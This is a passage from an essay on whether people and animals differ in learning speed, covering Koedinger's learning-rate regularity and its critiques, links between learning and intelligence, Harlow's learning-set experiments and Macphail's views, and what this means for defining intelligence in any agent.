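Educational software records every attempt a student makes, so researchers can follow learning step by step instead of subtracting one test score from another. *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1.3 million attempts by nearly 7,000 students. The 27 datasets covered maths, science and language courses from elementary school to college. Students practised a particular skill in each task, and the software gave them further instruction when they made mistakes.

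Their model treats learning as a straight line:

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = (\theta + \theta_i + \beta_k) + (\delta + \delta_i + \gamma_k)\, T$$

Here $p$ is the probability that student $i$ does a task on skill $k$ correctly on the first try, and $T$ is the number of times the student has already practised that skill. The left-hand side is the log odds of a correct answer, which is 0 for a probability of 50% and about 1.4 for 80%. The first bracket is the starting level, an average plus adjustments for the student and the skill. The second is the learning rate, made up in the same way.

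Students started at about 65% correct on average, with the lower half at about 55% and the upper half at about 75%. They then typically improved by about 0.1 log odds, or 2.5 percentage points, with each attempt. This rate varied little between students. Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, found almost the same pattern among 7,161 users of their company's study app, Campus AI. The table shows how many attempts students needed to reach 80% correct. The first row compares students with different starting levels and the same learning rate, and the second compares students with the same starting level and different learning rates.

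| Students differ in | Koedinger, lower quartile | Koedinger, upper quartile | Campus AI, lower quartile | Campus AI, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 13 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Learning rate | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

The company Carnegie Learning also found relatively small differences in learning rate among more than 15,000 students on six maths topics, as Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali report in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*. In KQED's *A group of scientists set out to study quick learners*, Koedinger compares students to marathon runners who started at different times, where the first to finish may only have started earlier.

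But the students in these studies had usually had lessons on the material before they used the software. Justin Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, objects that the model leaves out what they learned from those lessons. Suppose two students know nothing about a topic and hear the same lecture. Afterward, one can solve 75% of the problems and the other 55%, and both improve at the same rate with practice. The model records different starting knowledge and equal learning rates, although one student learned far more from the lecture. Skycak also thinks the rates are less alike than the word "astonishing" suggests. With the study's typical values, a student at the upper quartile improves about 22% faster than one at the lower quartile.

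The size of the differences in learning rate also depends on how much practice the researchers include. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, fitted the same model to 26 of the 27 datasets and got nearly the same results. Then they kept only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. In the 20 datasets they could compare, the spread in starting levels hardly changed, but the spread in learning rates grew by a median of 118%.

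A likely reason is that learning slows as people approach mastery, so a straight line through someone's first ten attempts is steeper than one through their first hundred. Long runs of practice make everyone's line look flat. Students also stop at different points, because many programs move them on once they have mastered a skill. Lee and colleagues don't say which of these explanations is right.

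Their figures for one high-school geometry course show how much this can matter. In practice runs of ten attempts or fewer, a student one standard deviation above the average learning rate improved three times as fast as a student one standard deviation below it, compared with only 1.4 times as fast in longer runs. In the short runs, a one-standard-deviation advantage in learning rate made up for an equally large disadvantage in starting level after about six attempts, but in the longer runs it took 54. It is fair to conclude that students differ a great deal in what they know when they begin to practise, but the claim that they hardly differ in how fast they learn is much less secure.

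### Where learning and intelligence go together

Learning correlates with intelligence when people learn something entirely new. In *Creativity supports learning through associative thinking* (Luchini, Kaufman and colleagues, 2025), American students learned the English meanings of Lithuanian words. They remembered about 20 at the end of the session and 16 a day later. The students also took tests of fluid intelligence, which used puzzles such as number series, and of crystallised intelligence, which covered vocabulary and factual knowledge. Word learning correlated at 0.64 with fluid intelligence and 0.56 with crystallised intelligence.

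This study avoids the trouble with gain scores. Hardly any English speaker knows Lithuanian, so everyone starts near zero and the final score is the gain. The researchers also combined several tests of each kind of intelligence. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* reports that single mental tasks typically share only about 10% of their variance with an intelligence test, and that sets of tasks show stronger links because they filter out what is peculiar to each task.

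Over longer periods the relationship can be even stronger. Frey and Niileksela cite a study in which general intelligence at age 11 correlated at 0.81 with educational attainment at 16. This result would be strange if intelligence had nothing to do with how much people learn, but it doesn't show that intelligence is learning speed, since the more intelligent children probably also knew more at 11. Woodrow's tasks were also mostly simple and already understood, so practice may have made people quicker without requiring them to work out anything new.

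Raymond Cattell, who distinguished fluid from crystallised intelligence in the 1940s, later proposed that people build up crystallised intelligence by using fluid intelligence to learn. The strong correlation between the two, 0.77 in Luchini's study, fits this idea but does not establish it. A recent study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren concluded that fluid intelligence and the ability to learn associations strengthen each other over time, but *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* disputes this.

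Fluid intelligence is also relevant to Chen's objection that a learning definition would make children more intelligent than adults. People can solve more fluid-reasoning problems as they grow up, with a peak in early adulthood. If those problems measure the ability to learn, a twenty-year-old learns better than a ten-year-old, at least with that kind of material, and is therefore more intelligent under the learning definition, as most people would expect.

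### Bees, monkeys and Macphail

In 1984 the psychologist Wilhelm Angermeier compared how many rewards different animals needed before they reliably made a simple response. Bees, Colvin's example of instinct, were among the quickest to learn, and human babies were the slowest. Few people would take this as a ranking of intelligence. The number of rewards needed depends on how hungry the animal is, how well it can perceive the signal and whether it would naturally make the response.

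Harry Harlow measured something closer to learning how to learn. In an experiment he published in 1949, a monkey saw two objects, one of which had food under it. The food stayed with the same object for several trials, and then Harlow started a new problem with two new objects. The monkey could only guess on the first trial of each problem, but the result showed it which object to choose on the second. At first the monkeys learned each problem slowly. After about 300 problems, they chose correctly on the second trial about 97% of the time. Since the objects were new each time, the monkeys must have learned a general rule, which was to stay with the first object they chose if it had food under it and switch if it didn't.

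Other researchers used this kind of improvement to rank species, and the results looked more sensible. Rhesus monkeys improved faster than cats, and cats faster than rats. But the problems relied on sight, which suits monkeys better than rats. In 1974, Burton Slotnick and Howard Katz gave rats problems based on smells, and the rats improved quickly too.

In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), the British psychologist Euan Macphail concluded from cases like this that there was no good evidence of any difference in intellect, in kind or in degree, among vertebrates other than humans. One species might fail at a task that another could do because of its senses, movements or motivation. He thought humans differed because they have language.

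Macphail was right that one failure is weak evidence about an animal's intellect. But his position is very hard to refute, because a defender can always suggest another way a test was unfair to a fish. As with Han's participants, finding no clear difference also does not establish equality, especially when the tests are crude. Many of his critics thought the flexible problem-solving of apes, and later of crows, was better evidence of a difference than he allowed.

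### From people and animals to any agent

Correlations among people can't show what intelligence is in general, because they depend on how much people differ. People run with their legs, but the number of legs hardly helps to predict who will win a race, because nearly everyone has two. Similarly, if everyone learned at the same speed, learning speed would have no correlation with IQ, but it could still be what separates people from a machine that never learns.

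Some of the measurement problems apply to any agent. A program's measured rate of improvement, like the geometry students', can change with the number of attempts the examiner includes. But an examiner can restore a program, unlike a person, to its original state and repeat the test a thousand times to average out the noise in its gains.

The findings also cast doubt on the idea that an agent has one learning speed. Woodrow's volunteers improved at different rates on different tasks, and rats that learned slowly by sight learned quickly by smell. This strengthens the objection that Wang's rate of improvement depends on the examiner's choice of tasks. The objection is less of a problem for Chollet, who makes that choice explicit.
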